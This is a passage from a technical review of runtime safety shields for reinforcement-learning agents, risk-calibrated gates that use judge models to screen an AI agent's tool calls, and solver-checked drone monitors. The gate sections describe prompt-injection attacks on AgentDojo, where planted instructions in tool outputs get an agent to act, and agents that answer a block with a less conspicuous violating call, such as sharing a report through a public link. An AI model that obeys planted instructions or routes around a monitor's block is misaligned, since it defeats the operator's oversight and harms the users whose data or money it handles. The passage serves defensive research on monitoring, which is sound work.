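Changing the probabilities adapts the example to other limits. For a limit of 10%, the first step could fail immediately 5% of the time, end safely 85% of the time, and lead to each room 5% of the time. The total risk is then 10% if the agent is reckless in one room and 15% if it is reckless in both. The theorem doesn't cover every environment. For instance, if the agent makes only one decision, the shield can calculate the total risk from that decision alone.

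The same paper shows that the δ-shield can be both too permissive and too strict with the same δ. Suppose δ = 0.5 and the risk limit is 10%. If the safest action carries a risk of 10% and another carries 20%, the shield allows the second, which breaks the limit in one step. If one action has no risk and the only other carries 10%, the shield blocks the second, even though no policy can break the limit.

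### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Since a shield cannot observe the runs that did not happen, Heck and colleagues describe two shields that make opposite assumptions about them.

The optimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would act as safely as possible in every run it did not take. For each choice the agent makes, the shield multiplies the increase in the lowest achievable risk by the probability of reaching that point, and adds the result to a running total. This total may not exceed the risk limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. If a choice would push the total over that allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions.

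In one of Heck and colleagues' examples, an agent meets three hazards in a row, each fatal with probability 10%. It can avoid the first two but not the third, so its lowest achievable risk is 10%. With a limit of 20%, the allowance is 10 percentage points. Accepting the first hazard raises the lowest achievable risk to 19%, which uses 9 points. Accepting the second would use another 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 points, but only 1 remains, so the shield blocks it and the total risk is 19%.

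The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent would act as dangerously as possible in every other run. An agent that accepted all three hazards would have a total risk of 27.1%, which is 7.1 percentage points over the limit. The shield allows only the safest actions until the agent has avoided at least 7.1 points of risk. It blocks the first hazard, which lowers the worst possible total to 19%, and then allows any action. If the agent accepts the second hazard, its total risk is again 19%.

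In the two-room example, the optimistic shield allows the reckless action in both rooms, because being reckless in only one room uses exactly the 50% allowance. An agent that is reckless in both then fails every time. The pessimistic shield blocks the reckless action in both rooms. In general, the optimistic shield is maximally permissive but not safe, while the pessimistic shield is safe but may interfere with agents that were within the limit. The optimistic shield still allows only runs that some safe agent could have produced, and the pessimistic shield blocks a choice only if some unsafe agent could have made the same choices up to that point.

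Keeping a tally also solves the problem in the three-state counterexample. With a limit of 9%, the optimistic shield has an allowance of 4 points. It blocks a, which would use 5 points, and allows c, which uses 4. It then blocks d because no points are left. The agent fails 9% of the time. Optimism is harmless here because only the last action has a random outcome, so an agent that doesn't randomise can follow only one path up to that action.

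### Saturated shields

Some safe shields between the two extremes could not allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. Heck and colleagues call these saturated. In the two-room example, one saturated shield allows the reckless action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Others allow it with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right, for any p between 0 and 1, so the total risk is at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 50%. Saturated shields exist for every environment and every achievable limit, although the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and does not construct one.

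Heck and colleagues arrange shields in a lattice, an ordering in which any two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. Shield A is below shield B if B allows every policy that A allows. To make the ordering exact, they consider only shields that replace a blocked choice with the safest actions in a standard way. The least upper bound of two shields allows a choice if either shield does, and the greatest lower bound allows it only if both do. The bottom shield allows only the safest actions, and the top shield allows everything.

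The join of two safe shields can be unsafe. For example, the shield that permits recklessness in the left room and the one that permits it in the right room are each safe, but their join permits it in both. The join of all saturated shields is the optimistic shield. The pessimistic shield lies at or below every saturated shield, and Heck and colleagues conjecture that it is their greatest lower bound.

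No saturated shield is stricter than another, so an engineer has to choose one, and lowering the risk limit does not determine the choice. Suppose that at a limit of 50%, the engineer uses the shield that permits recklessness only on the left. At 40%, a saturated shield may permit it only on the right, with probability up to 80%. An agent that is careful on the left and reckless 80% of the time on the right would never fail under the first shield but would fail 40% of the time under the second. Lowering the limit therefore reduces the maximum possible risk, but it can increase an agent's actual risk up to that maximum.

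### Building a shield from past runs

Heck and colleagues use an agent's recorded choices to build a safe shield that is less cautious than the pessimistic one. The procedure starts with the shield that allows only the safest actions. It takes the recorded choices one at a time, each with the history that led to it, and calculates the highest total risk that any agent could reach if the shield also allowed that choice. It adds the choice if that risk is within the limit and skips it otherwise. The shield is safe at every stage and gets closer to a saturated shield as more choices come in.

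What the shield permits depends on the order of the records. If the left room comes first, the shield permits recklessness there and must always block it on the right after that. An early choice that is rarely useful can therefore use up the allowed risk that a more useful choice would have needed later.

Engineers can also build the shield while the agent is running, but only if they wait until the end of a run to change it. Suppose the shield changed as soon as the agent proposed a new action. If the agent entered the left room and proposed the reckless action, the procedure would calculate that allowing it there gives a total risk of 50%, and would allow it. If the agent entered the right room instead, the procedure would start from the same original shield, make the same calculation, and allow the reckless action there. An agent that is reckless in both rooms would therefore fail every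 time, although each shield used was safe. The guarantee for a safe shield assumes that the same shield covers all possible runs, and a change mid-run makes the shield depend on which run happened.

Heck and colleagues therefore update their online shield only between runs. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up and may allow it from the next run on.

Jansen and colleagues change their shield during a run. If the agent stops making progress, they lower δ slightly to permit more actions, then restore it once progress resumes. This takes no extra computing time, because the risks are already in a table. It also doesn't weaken any guarantee on total risk, because the δ-shield doesn't provide one.

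### How the new shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on four tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. Each task had three agents. One had learned to maximise reward without regard to safety, one had learned to prefer safe choices, and one acted at random. Each task also had three limits on total risk, making 36 combinations in all. The table shows some results for the reward-maximising agent. Each entry gives the total risk, then the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed.

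| Task and limit | Risk without a shield | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10.0%, 20% | 10.0%, 20% |
| Battery, 5% | 47.9% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 4.7%, 84% | 5.0%, 85% |
| Small drone task, 5% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 0.1%, 21% | 4.9%, 25% | 5.0%, 26% |
| Small drone task, 20% | 24.0% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16.0%, 54% | 20.0%, 66% |
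| Large drone task, 20% | 91.2% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 19.7%, 73% | 20.0%, 74% |

The offline shield, which Heck and colleagues built from a million recorded steps, used almost exactly the risk it was permitted. The additive δ-shield often behaved like the classical shield or like no shield, and it exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. On the large drone task, however, it stayed within 20% and allowed more actions than either new shield. An engineer could use it there, but only after measuring that agent's risk. The original δ-shield, which uses a ratio, allowed exactly what the classical shield did, because the agent could avoid every risk in all four tasks.

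The optimistic and pessimistic shields did badly. The pessimistic shield permitted little more than the classical one. The optimistic shield let the random agent in the corridor fail 73% of the time when the limit was 5%. When an agent acts at random, each individual run is very improbable and adds little to the tally, even though the combined risk of all the runs is large.

Even the new safe shields interfered with agents that needed no shield. The random agent on the battery task had a total risk of 13.1%, well within the highest limit of 20%, yet the offline shield blocked 16% of its actions. The impossibility theorem explains why some needless blocking can be unavoidable, but this shield may also have been built from too few runs. On the small drone task, a million steps from the random agent produced an offline shield that was no more permissive than the classical one, probably because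 a random agent seldom repeats the same history. A version based only on the current state allowed 81% of actions on that task at the 20% limit, compared with 72% for the version that used the history. On most of the other tasks, ignoring the history made the shield considerably more restrictive.

The shields required modest computation. Even the slowest, the online shield, made about 700 decisions per second on the small drone task, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield. All the results assume that the model of the environment is exactly right.

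### Giving the agent a risk allowance

The two-room example defeats a shield because it doesn't know what the agent would do in the other room. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in effect make the agent commit itself in advance. Their shield adds a number to each state, the safety level, which is the highest probability of disaster the agent may still incur from there. At the start, this equals the limit on total risk. With each action, the agent must also declare a safety level for every state it might reach next. The shield enforces two conditions:

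- The average of the declared levels, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, must not exceed the current level.
- No declared level may be lower than the lowest achievable risk of that state.

In the two-room example, the agent starts with a level of 50%. It can declare 100% for the left room and 0% for the right, which averages 50%. It is then allowed to be reckless only if it enters the left room. It could equally have declared the opposite.

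On the grid with the pit, a 10% limit prevents the robot from taking the shortcut every time, because the shortcut has a 19% risk. But the robot can choose at random, and the shield then averages the risk over its choices too. The robot can declare a risk of 19% for the first wet cell and 0 for the dry cell above the start, and take the shortcut with probability 10/19, or about 53%. Its total risk is then exactly 10%.

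The safety level works like a barrier certificate. It never rises on average and is 1 in every bad state, so an agent that starts at a level of 0.1 reaches a bad state with probability at most 0.1. This bound holds whatever the agent has learned, so it applies from the first training run. Like the barrier monitor's limit on false alarms, the bound covers each run separately, so accidents can still add up over many training runs.

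The calculation must not underestimate the lowest achievable risks. If it gave 8% for a wet cell whose true minimum was higher, the agent could declare a level of 8% there and then find no action that kept to it. The usual algorithm, value iteration, approaches the true value from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a version that also computes upper bounds.

They also prove that if the lowest achievable risks are known exactly, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best of all policies within the limit. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the agent gives the shield information that Heck and colleagues' shields don't receive. However, an engineer has to train the agent to make these declarations, while Heck and colleagues' shields work on an agent that is already trained.

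Hamel-De le Court and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on several grids, a simplified Pac-Man and a data-streaming task. They compared the shielded agents with unshielded PPO and with two established methods that build a risk limit into the learning process. The shielded agents stayed within the limit throughout training. The established methods seemed to learn the limit but earned clearly less reward. The Pac-Man task had over 100,000 states, even after the researchers left out the coins, which do not affect safety.

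### What an agent learns under a shield

A shield also changes what the agent learns. In two of the grid tasks, an agent had to get past a field of lava, with a 4% chance at each step of moving in a direction it did not choose. Unshielded PPO learned almost at once to go straight ahead. With a shield limiting total risk to 1%, the agent learned to cross by a bridge in one task and to walk around the lava in the other. It reached the goal almost every time but took considerably longer to learn. Each task used only one limit, so these experiments don't show how a stricter limit would change the route.

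In theory, the effect depends on the kind of shield. Suppose that in the three-state counterexample, action a earns 10 points on average, d earns 8 and each safe action earns 5. An agent that learns the best policy under the δ-shield will take a at δ = 0.50, b, c and d at δ = 0.55, and b and the safe action in s₁ at δ = 1. Its risk is 10%, 16% and 5% respectively, so raising δ can still increase risk after training.

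Tightening a limit on total risk cannot increase the risk if the agent learns the best policy available and keeps its old policy when another is equally good. Suppose the best policy under the looser limit has a total risk of R. If R is within the stricter limit, that policy is still the best, so the agent keeps it. If R is above the stricter limit, the new policy must have a lower risk than R. With a limit of 8% in the counterexample, the best policy takes route a 60% of the time and the safest route otherwise, for a total risk of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%. If the agent hasn't finished learning, tightening the limit may still increase its risk, though never above the stricter limit.

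A shield can also make learning faster, because the agent loses less often and has more time to explore. Jansen and colleagues trained Pac-Man agents for 300 games with and without a δ-shield. On a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. The shield looked ten steps ahead, which was not far enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent. They did not compare different values of δ.

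A shield used in training has to stay in place for as long as the agent is in use, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train an agent whose unsafe proposals the shield replaces. The trainer can penalise the agent for each unsafe proposal, but this doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them all. Or the trainer can give the unsafe proposal the reward that the replacement earned, but then the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals.

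Loosening the shield after training causes a similar problem. An agent trained at δ = 1 in the counterexample has never taken c or visited s₂, so it has not learned whether d is a good action. Engineers can at least calculate from the model how an agent with a fixed policy will respond to a block, whereas an agent built on a language model may respond with a new plan.

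## A gate on an AI agent's tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts by making tool calls, which are requests to run a function such as sending an email or transferring money. A gate can use a second model, the judge, to score each call before it runs. In Ray's experiments, the judge rates how likely the call is to break a rule on security, privacy, permissions or payments, using a whole number from 0 to 100. Dividing this number by 100 gives a hazard score, so a lower threshold θ is stricter. The agent continues after a block and may react to it, so the gate works in a closed loop.

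### Errors on recorded calls

In an open-loop test on a file of recorded calls, a stricter gate never misses more violations, but it may block more harmless calls. Suppose a judge gives four violations the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and six harmless calls the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold θ at 0.75, the gate misses two violations and blocks no harmless calls. At θ = 0.55 it misses one violation and blocks one harmless call, and at θ = 0.25 it misses no violations and blocks three harmless calls.

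A better judge would offer a better tradeoff between false alarms and missed violations, up to a limit that Ray takes from a classical theorem of Neyman and Pearson. Each thing the judge could observe about a call has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability among violations divided by its probability among harmless calls. Among all rules that use the same information, blocking the calls with the highest ratios gives the fewest false alarms for a given miss rate. More information cannot make the best possible rule worse, but a particular judge may fail to use it.

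Ray tested whether judges take into account who gave an instruction. He made 123 pairs of cases with identical calls and text. In each pair, the instruction came from the user in one case and from the output of a tool, which has no authority to give instructions, in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) gave the unauthorised case a higher score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the other 108. The smallest judge, with half a billion, never distinguished the two cases.

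### How the agent responds to a block

Ray gives a two-step example in which recorded calls are not enough to determine a gate's effect. Two agents, A and B, each propose two calls, and the judge gives every call the same score. The first call is a violation with probability q. If it goes through, both agents follow it with a harmless call, so without a gate they behave identically. If the gate blocks it, A's second call is harmless, while B tries again with a call that is a violation with probability p.

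Suppose the operator tolerates no violations. The gate must block the first call from either agent, because the operator can't tell from the score whether the call is harmful. It can then allow A's second call but must block B's. The expected number of harmless calls blocked is 1 − q for A and (1 − q) + (1 − p) for B. With q = 20% and p = 50%, that is 0.8 for A and 1.3 for B.

An operator who has only ungated logs and judge scores has the same data for both agents, so no analysis of those data can determine which cost applies, however many runs there are. Ray's paper is a single-author preprint, but anyone can check this argument by hand.

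When scores vary, a stricter threshold can cause a violation. Suppose a user asks an assistant to share a report with a colleague. The assistant proposes a link that only the colleague can open, and the judge scores this call 0.6. At θ = 0.7, the gate allows the call and the assistant finishes the task. At θ = 0.5, the gate blocks it, so the assistant proposes a public link instead. A public link breaks the company's rules, but the judge scores this call 0.4 and the gate allows it. Nested halts still holds for each call, but as in the shield counterexample, the extra block leads the agent to a situation it would not otherwise have reached.

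If the operator knows how the agent responds to blocks, it is possible to calculate the best gate. In a small model that Ray works out completely, the agent's first call gets a high score 40% of the time and a low score 60% of the time. High-scoring calls are violations in 80% of cases and low-scoring ones in 20%. An allowed call ends the run, and a blocked call leads to one retry. The retry always gets the low score. It is a violation 60% of the time if the first call scored high, but only 2% of the time if the first call scored low. These numbers give the following results:

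| Gate | Runs with a violation | Harmless calls blocked per run |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 44% | 0 |
| Block high scores | 36% | 0.08 |
| Block every call | 0% | 1.31 |
| Block high scores and any retry | 12% | 0.24 |
| Block every first call, and the retry if the first call scored high | 1.2% | 0.72 |

In a log of ungated runs, blocking high-scoring calls appears to reduce the share of runs with violations from 44% to 12%. In use, the gate reduces it only to 36%, because the agent retries after a blocked call, and most of these retries are also violations that the gate lets through.

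A single fixed threshold can produce only the first three rows. The last row requires a gate that stores the score of the call it blocked. Ray also lets the operator pick between two gates at random at the start of each run. With violations limited to 5% of runs, the best mixture of fixed thresholds blocks 1.14 harmless calls per run, while the best mixture of gates with memory blocks 0.55. For a real agent, however, the operator would have to estimate the retry probabilities by running experiments with a gate in place.

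### Running the agent again with a gate

Ray ran such experiments on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Some of the text it read during the tasks contained planted instructions, and an attack succeeded if the agent carried them out. Ray ran 949 episodes without a gate and 949 with each of two gates.

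| Gate | Successful attacks | Calls blocked | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 (4.7%) | 0% | 25.4% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, θ = 0.5 | 4 (0.4%) | 78% | 18.0% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, θ = 0.7 | 30 (3.2%) | 12% | 24.3% |

The gates use different judges and thresholds, so the table doesn't show the effect of making one gate stricter. The drop from 45 attacks to 30 could be due to chance, but the drop to 4 is far too large for that.

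The first gate achieved its result by blocking most of the agent's calls. In the 560 office episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the first gate blocked 85% of the calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

Ray varied the threshold for a third judge, Gemma-2-9B, on the banking and Slack tasks, using settings of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. None of them clearly reduced successful attacks. On banking, the setting that blocked the most calls blocked 35% of them, but successful attacks only fell from 12 to 9 in 144 episodes, and task completion fell from 41% to 33%. On Slack, the gate blocked at most 3% of calls, and successful attacks ranged from 20 to 28, compared with 25 without a gate. These results are too noisy to show whether a stricter threshold helps or hurts.

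Ray reran the 389 banking, Slack and travel episodes and compared the outcomes task by task to find out whether a gate can cause attacks to succeed. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 29 and 22. Comparing only the totals would miss these new attacks, since the gate with the 7-billion-parameter judge reduced the total by only 7, although the outcome changed in 51 episodes.

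Ray concludes that the attacks that succeeded only with a gate prove that blocking changes what the agent does later. This is plausible, because a gate that only removed calls from an otherwise unchanged run would be unlikely to make an attack succeed. But outcomes also vary between runs for other reasons. On the same 389 episodes, 45 attacks succeeded without a gate in the first experiment and 38 in the second. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, 4 succeeded in the first and 9 in the second. In the first experiment, the 7-billion-parameter judge blocked no travel calls, yet 9 travel attacks succeeded with that gate and 8 without it.

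Ray used settings meant to keep the models' outputs constant, but acknowledges that the software's results still varied slightly. He doesn't report a task-by-task comparison of two ungated runs, which would show how many attacks appear by chance. Some or all of the 5 and 22 attacks may therefore have had nothing to do with a block. The experiment supports testing agents with the gate switched on, but it doesn't measure how often blocking causes an attack.

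### Limiting the risk of a whole episode

An agent may make many calls in one episode, and a single missed violation can do harm. Ray describes two ways to choose a threshold that limits the probability of missing one or more violations in an episode. Both use conformal risk control, the method used to set λ for the monitor on a chatbot's answers.

One way to limit the risk over an episode is to divide it among the steps. If an episode has at most H calls and its risk limit is δ, the operator calibrates the gate to miss at most a share δ/H of violations at each step. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the risk over H steps is at most δ, even if errors at different steps are related.

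Dividing the limit across the steps makes calibration much more demanding. With a limit of 5% and 20 steps, the gate may miss only 0.25% of violations at each step. The operator needs at least 399 recorded violations before the method can choose a threshold that allows any tool calls. The method is also more cautious than necessary when violations are rare, because summing the limits for each step allows for a violation at every step.

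The other way is to calibrate on whole episodes. For each recorded episode, the operator finds the lowest score among its violations. The gate would miss at least one violation in that episode exactly when this score is below θ. The operator then chooses the highest θ for which the share of episodes with a missed violation, corrected for sample size, is at most δ. With δ set to 5%, the method can work with as few as 19 episodes, whatever their length, but it requires the recorded episodes as a whole to resemble future ones.

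Both methods can fail if the agent reacts to the gate. If it responds to a block with a less conspicuous version of the same call, the violations that reach the gate will have lower scores than the recorded ones. Episodes recorded without a gate also omit whatever the agent would have proposed after a block. A stricter threshold may then increase the risk in use, although it can't in the recordings. An operator could instead run new episodes at each candidate threshold and test the thresholds in a fixed order, as in *Learn then Test*, which works for a risk curve of any shape.

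Even without feedback, the certificate can be useless if the operator has little data, as when all 23 of Ray's judges received thresholds that blocked everything at a 5% limit. Ray tried four limits for each judge, which gave 92 results:

- In 24 cases the gate blocked everything.
- In 26 the data supported a miss rate within the limit, after allowing for sampling error.
- In the other 42 the measured rate was within the limit, but the true rate could easily have been above it.

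Calibration on benign data also doesn't cover inputs that someone has manipulated to mislead the judge.

### A threshold for each kind of field

A tool call usually has several fields, and they carry different risks. When an agent pays an invoice that arrived by email, it has to take the amount from the email, but hidden text in the email should not decide which account receives the money. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) therefore give each of six kinds of field its own threshold. The kinds include "targets" (recipients and accounts), credentials, commands and ordinary content.

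The gate gives each field in a tool call a hazard score, which is higher the more the field's value resembles untrusted text and the less it resembles the user's request. It allows the field if the score is at or below the threshold for that kind of field. Otherwise, it restores a trusted value if one is available. If none is, it refuses the field or asks a person.

A single limit over all fields gives little protection to a rare kind of field. In the test data, about 12% of fields were targets. If the operator limits violations to 1% of all fields, 10 violations are acceptable among 1,000 fields. All 10 could fall on the 120 targets, making 8.3% of them wrong. In general, an overall limit of α guarantees only a limit of α/p for a kind that makes up a share p of all fields. To guarantee at most 1% for targets, a gate that ignored the kinds would have to keep violations to at most about 0.12%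 of all fields.

This happened in the experiments. With GPT-4o as the agent and an overall limit of 10%, the gate let through violations in 10.5% of target fields. With separate thresholds, it let through none. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the gate let every attacked target through even though the overall violation rate was 2.9%.

Each separate threshold needs enough data of its own kind. As with whole calls, n examples cannot support a limit below 1/(n + 1). For each of the six models they tested, Rahman and colleagues had between 145 and 531 target fields for calibration, enough for a 1% limit. They never had more than 22 credentials, which cannot support a limit below 4.3%, so they combined credentials with targets and commands under one threshold. The certificate then covers only the combined group, so credentials could again exceed the limit while the group as a whole met it.

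A limit on targets can also be less protective than it sounds, because the rate counts fields that nobody attacked. In the benchmarks, attackers had tried to change between 85% and 94% of targets. If they tried to change only 1% in ordinary use, a gate that let every attack through would still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues propose calibrating only on attacked fields, so that the limit doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

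Across the six models, separate thresholds reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.7% to zero, but the agents also completed fewer tasks. They completed 35.1% of tasks without any defence, 25.2% when the gate restored trusted values, and 9.9% when it rejected the flagged calls. A simpler gate, modelled on an earlier system called PACT, let 2.1% of attacks succeed, and the agents completed 32.3% of tasks when it restored values and 27.2% when it rejected calls.

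The experiments show that separate thresholds catch errors that a single limit hides. But all these figures come from replaying recorded runs, so no agent had a chance to respond to a block. The experiments therefore can't show whether the agents would have found another way to carry out the planted instructions or complete the tasks.

### Several gates with a veto

An operator may want three separate gates to check whether the agent has permission, whether the organisation can afford the action, and whether the agent is relying on valid data. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) studies how to combine them. Each gate returns one of five responses, ranked from "admit" to "block", and the system follows the strictest one returned.

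If no gate changes the action, the order of the gates doesn't matter, because the strictest of several responses is the same in any order. Adding a gate never permits more, because adding a response can't make the strictest one milder. As with nested halts, this holds for one proposed action at a time, and an additional gate can still lead the agent to propose a different action.

Giving each judge in a gate a veto can reduce misses but can also add false alarms. Suppose each of two judges misses 20% of violations and blocks 10% of harmless calls. By a formula in Ray's paper, a gate that blocks a call when either judge flags it misses between 0% and 20% of violations. It blocks between 10% and 20% of harmless calls. The exact figures depend on how often the judges make the same mistakes, and the second judge makes no difference if they always err together.

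Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, apply the same principle to thresholds that change over time. Each stage of their system can only restrict what earlier stages decided. An automatic controller can tighten the thresholds when the agent's behaviour drifts, but never loosen them. If it can't tighten them any further, it stops the agent. They prove that the controller always has a permitted move, which is true simply because stopping is always permitted. They describe the theorem as deliberately weak. Only a human operator can loosen thresholds that the controller has tightened too much.

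Marín and Chaudhary expect tightening the gate to bring the agent's behaviour back towards normal, because the gate will block unusual calls. That would be true of Ray's agent A but not of agent B, which tries again when blocked. Marín and Chaudhary haven't tested the system quantitatively. They also leave open whether each stage can still only restrict calls when several stages run at once or one fails partway.

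### Adding up the gates' scores

Some systems add up scores instead of giving each gate a veto. Suppose each gate gives the action a score from 0 to 1, where 0 is meant as a veto. The system multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and lets the action through if the total is at least τ. Besanson shows that the total can override a veto exactly when

τ ≤ W − w,

where W is the sum of the weights and w is the smallest weight.

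A gate that vetoes an action adds nothing to the action's total, and each other gate adds at most its full weight. A vetoed action's total is therefore highest, at W − w, when only the gate with the smallest weight vetoes it and all the others add their full weight. If τ is above W − w, no vetoed action can pass. If τ is at or below W − w, an action with this highest total will pass despite the veto.

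With three gates of weight 1, W − w is 2. Every gate has a veto at τ = 2.5, but at τ = 2, full scores from two gates are enough to override the third. If the weights are 5, 3 and 2 and τ is 7.5, the first two gates have vetoes, but the third does not, because the other two can reach 8.

Adding a gate to a weighted sum can therefore let through an action that was previously blocked. Suppose three gates of weight 1 give an action scores of 0, 1 and 1. The total is 2, so the system blocks the action at τ = 2.5. If the operator adds a fourth gate of weight 1 and it approves the action, the total rises to 3 and the action goes through. To keep the action blocked, the operator would have to raise τ above 3.

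The condition covers only vetoes with a score of exactly 0. In Besanson's system, "escalate" also holds an action back so that a person can decide, but it scores 0.25. With three weights of 1 and τ = 2.2, the condition is met because 2.2 is above 2, so two approvals cannot override a veto. But if one gate escalates an action and the other two approve it, the total is 2.25, and the action goes through without a person seeing it.

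An earlier draft claimed that scoring systems of this kind could always override a veto. A reviewer refuted this with a counterexample, three equal weights and τ = 2.5, and Besanson replaced the claim with the condition above. He lists the general proof as still awaiting human review, although it is short enough for a reader to check. He tested the condition by computer on 1,064 cases with three gates and found no exceptions.

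### Gates that repair an action

A gate may correct an action instead of blocking it, and the correction can change something that another gate has already checked. Suppose a purchasing agent wants to order 10 units and has read a price of 5 per unit. A permission gate allows orders up to 70, so it approves this one, which costs 50. A data gate then detects that the price is out of date and corrects it to 10. The order now costs 100, which is over the limit, but the permission gate has already approved it.

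A wrong price can also block an acceptable order. If the agent had read a price of 10 when the correct price was 5, the permission gate would have blocked the order. Adding the data gate and checking the order again would let it through. A gate that makes repairs can therefore permit actions that the system would have blocked without it, which a gate that can only veto can't do.

Besanson's solution is to make the repairs first, recalculate everything that depends on them, and then run every gate on the final action. The action goes ahead only if no gate holds it. This works because every gate has then checked the action that will run. The proof requires each gate to return the same result whenever it receives the same input. It also requires that applying a repair a second time changes nothing, that a corrected value passes the data gate's checks, and that nothing relevant, such as the remaining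 budget, changes between the final check and the action.

Besanson tested this on simulated orders based on real sales data, with artificially added errors and no language model. In one run of 10,164 decisions, gates that judged only the original order let through 239 orders above the permission limit. With the second check, none got through in that run or in 29 others. He had deliberately set the limit between the order's value before and after the correction, so the 239 cases show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

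When two gates make repairs, the result can depend on which goes first. Suppose the order is again for 10 units at an outdated price of 5, and the correct price is 10. The budget gate can reduce an order that costs more than 60, and it also applies a limit on carbon emissions. If the data gate goes first, it corrects the price, which raises the cost to 100, and the budget gate then reduces the order to 5 units costing 50. If the budget gate goes first, it leaves the order unchanged because the listed cost is only 50. The data gate then corrects the price, which raises the cost to 100 and puts the order over budget.

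Besanson compared the two orders of repair on 243 combinations of quantity, prices and budgets and got different results in 86. The results also differed in 150 of 200 combinations with randomly chosen values. These shares depend on the values he chose to test, so they don't predict how often the order would matter for real purchases.

A final check would reject the over-budget order, and the agent would then buy nothing even though 5 units would have been acceptable. The operator therefore needs to set the sequence of repairs as well as check the result. With three or more repairs, one may undo another or make it necessary again, and Besanson doesn't offer a general method for such cases.

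Repairs can also spread an error to later actions. Besanson's data gate replaces a suspicious price with the last one it accepted for the same product. If the gate accepts a wrong price that looks plausible, it may later use that price to "correct" others. In simulations of daily orders, this happened 14.7 times per run on average. Requiring three consistent prices in a row before trusting a new one reduced the average to 0.2, and using the median of the last three reduced it to 1.8. With either change, the gate still accepted the wrong price for the current order, because its checks couldn't detect that kind of error.

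## Monitors with machine-checked proofs

A reviewer caught the false claim in Besanson's early draft, but computers can also check proofs. A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean, accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from a small set of logical rules. An SMT solver, the kind of program that Jin and colleagues used on driving rules, searches for a case where a claim fails. Researchers have applied both to monitors because a faulty monitor can miss a danger or trigger an emergency measure for no reason.

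### A drone with three emergency measures

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built monitors written in the language Lola into one of its unmanned aircraft. A Lola specification takes in streams of sensor readings and computes new streams from them, one value per time step. Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues, in *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, give an example for a drone that a complex program, possibly a neural network, flies. Their group comes from DLR and CISPA, a German research centre for information security. This is a shortened version:

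```
input altitude, speed, distance : Float32
input landing, outside, gear_ready : Bool

output brake     := altitude < 1.0 and speed < 10.0 and distance > 20.0
output parachute := outside and altitude > 100.0
output go_around := landing and altitude >= 10.0
                    and (speed > 10.0 or not gear_ready)

assume <a1> not (landing and outside)
assert <a1> not (brake and parachute) and not (brake and go_around)
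            and not (parachute and go_around)
assert <a2> parachute -> altitude > 100.0
```

The inputs are readings, and "outside" means the drone has left its permitted area. The three outputs are emergency measures: stop the take-off, release a parachute, or break off the landing and try again. The "assume" line is the engineers' claim about how the drone operates. The "assert" lines are the properties they want to prove, namely that the monitor never triggers two measures at once and never opens the parachute at 100 metres or below. The label "a1" links an assertion to the assumption it needs.

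The solver searches for readings that satisfy the definitions and the assumption but break an assertion, and here it finds none. Braking happens only below 1 metre, and the other two measures happen only at 10 metres or higher. Above 100 metres, the parachute and the go-around could coincide only if the drone were landing outside its area, which the assumption rules out.

Making one measure stricter can break this proof. Suppose an engineer lets the go-around act down to 0.5 metres instead of 10. A slow drone landing at 0.7 metres with its gear not ready may then get commands to brake and climb at the same time. Nested halts still holds for the go-around alone, but the engineer has to rerun the solver on all three measures together.

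Many specifications also refer to earlier readings, for example to count how long a drone has been too high. The solver can't check flights of every length separately, so Baumeister and colleagues use induction. The solver checks the first few steps, where earlier readings don't exist and Lola uses default values. It then assumes that the assertions held at the previous steps and checks that they hold at the next. For specifications that refer to later readings, it also checks the end of the flight.

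They prove that this method never accepts a specification that can violate its assertions while the assumptions hold, but it may reject a correct one. In their example, a total starts at 0 and stays there as long as its previous value was at most 10. Otherwise it grows by an input of at most 10. The total is always 0, but the solver can't prove that it never exceeds 100, because the induction step allows a previous value of 95, which an input of 10 would raise to 105. An engineer could avoid this by asserting that the total never exceeds 10, which induction can prove.

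### What the solver found

Baumeister and colleagues added assumptions and assertions to ten older specifications, which their developers had based on interviews with DLR engineers. The developers had tested them on logs and in simulations and thought they were correct. The solver exposed errors in four and a questionable tie in a fifth:

- A fuel monitor was meant to warn when the remaining fuel fell below 50%, 25% and 10%. It computed the share of fuel already used, so it would have given all three warnings with a full tank and none with an empty one.
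- A check for frozen sensors reported a fault if the very first reading was 0, because Lola had filled in the missing earlier readings with zeros.
- A monitor that chose between a laser and a camera could declare both trustworthy when each had a rating of exactly 50%.

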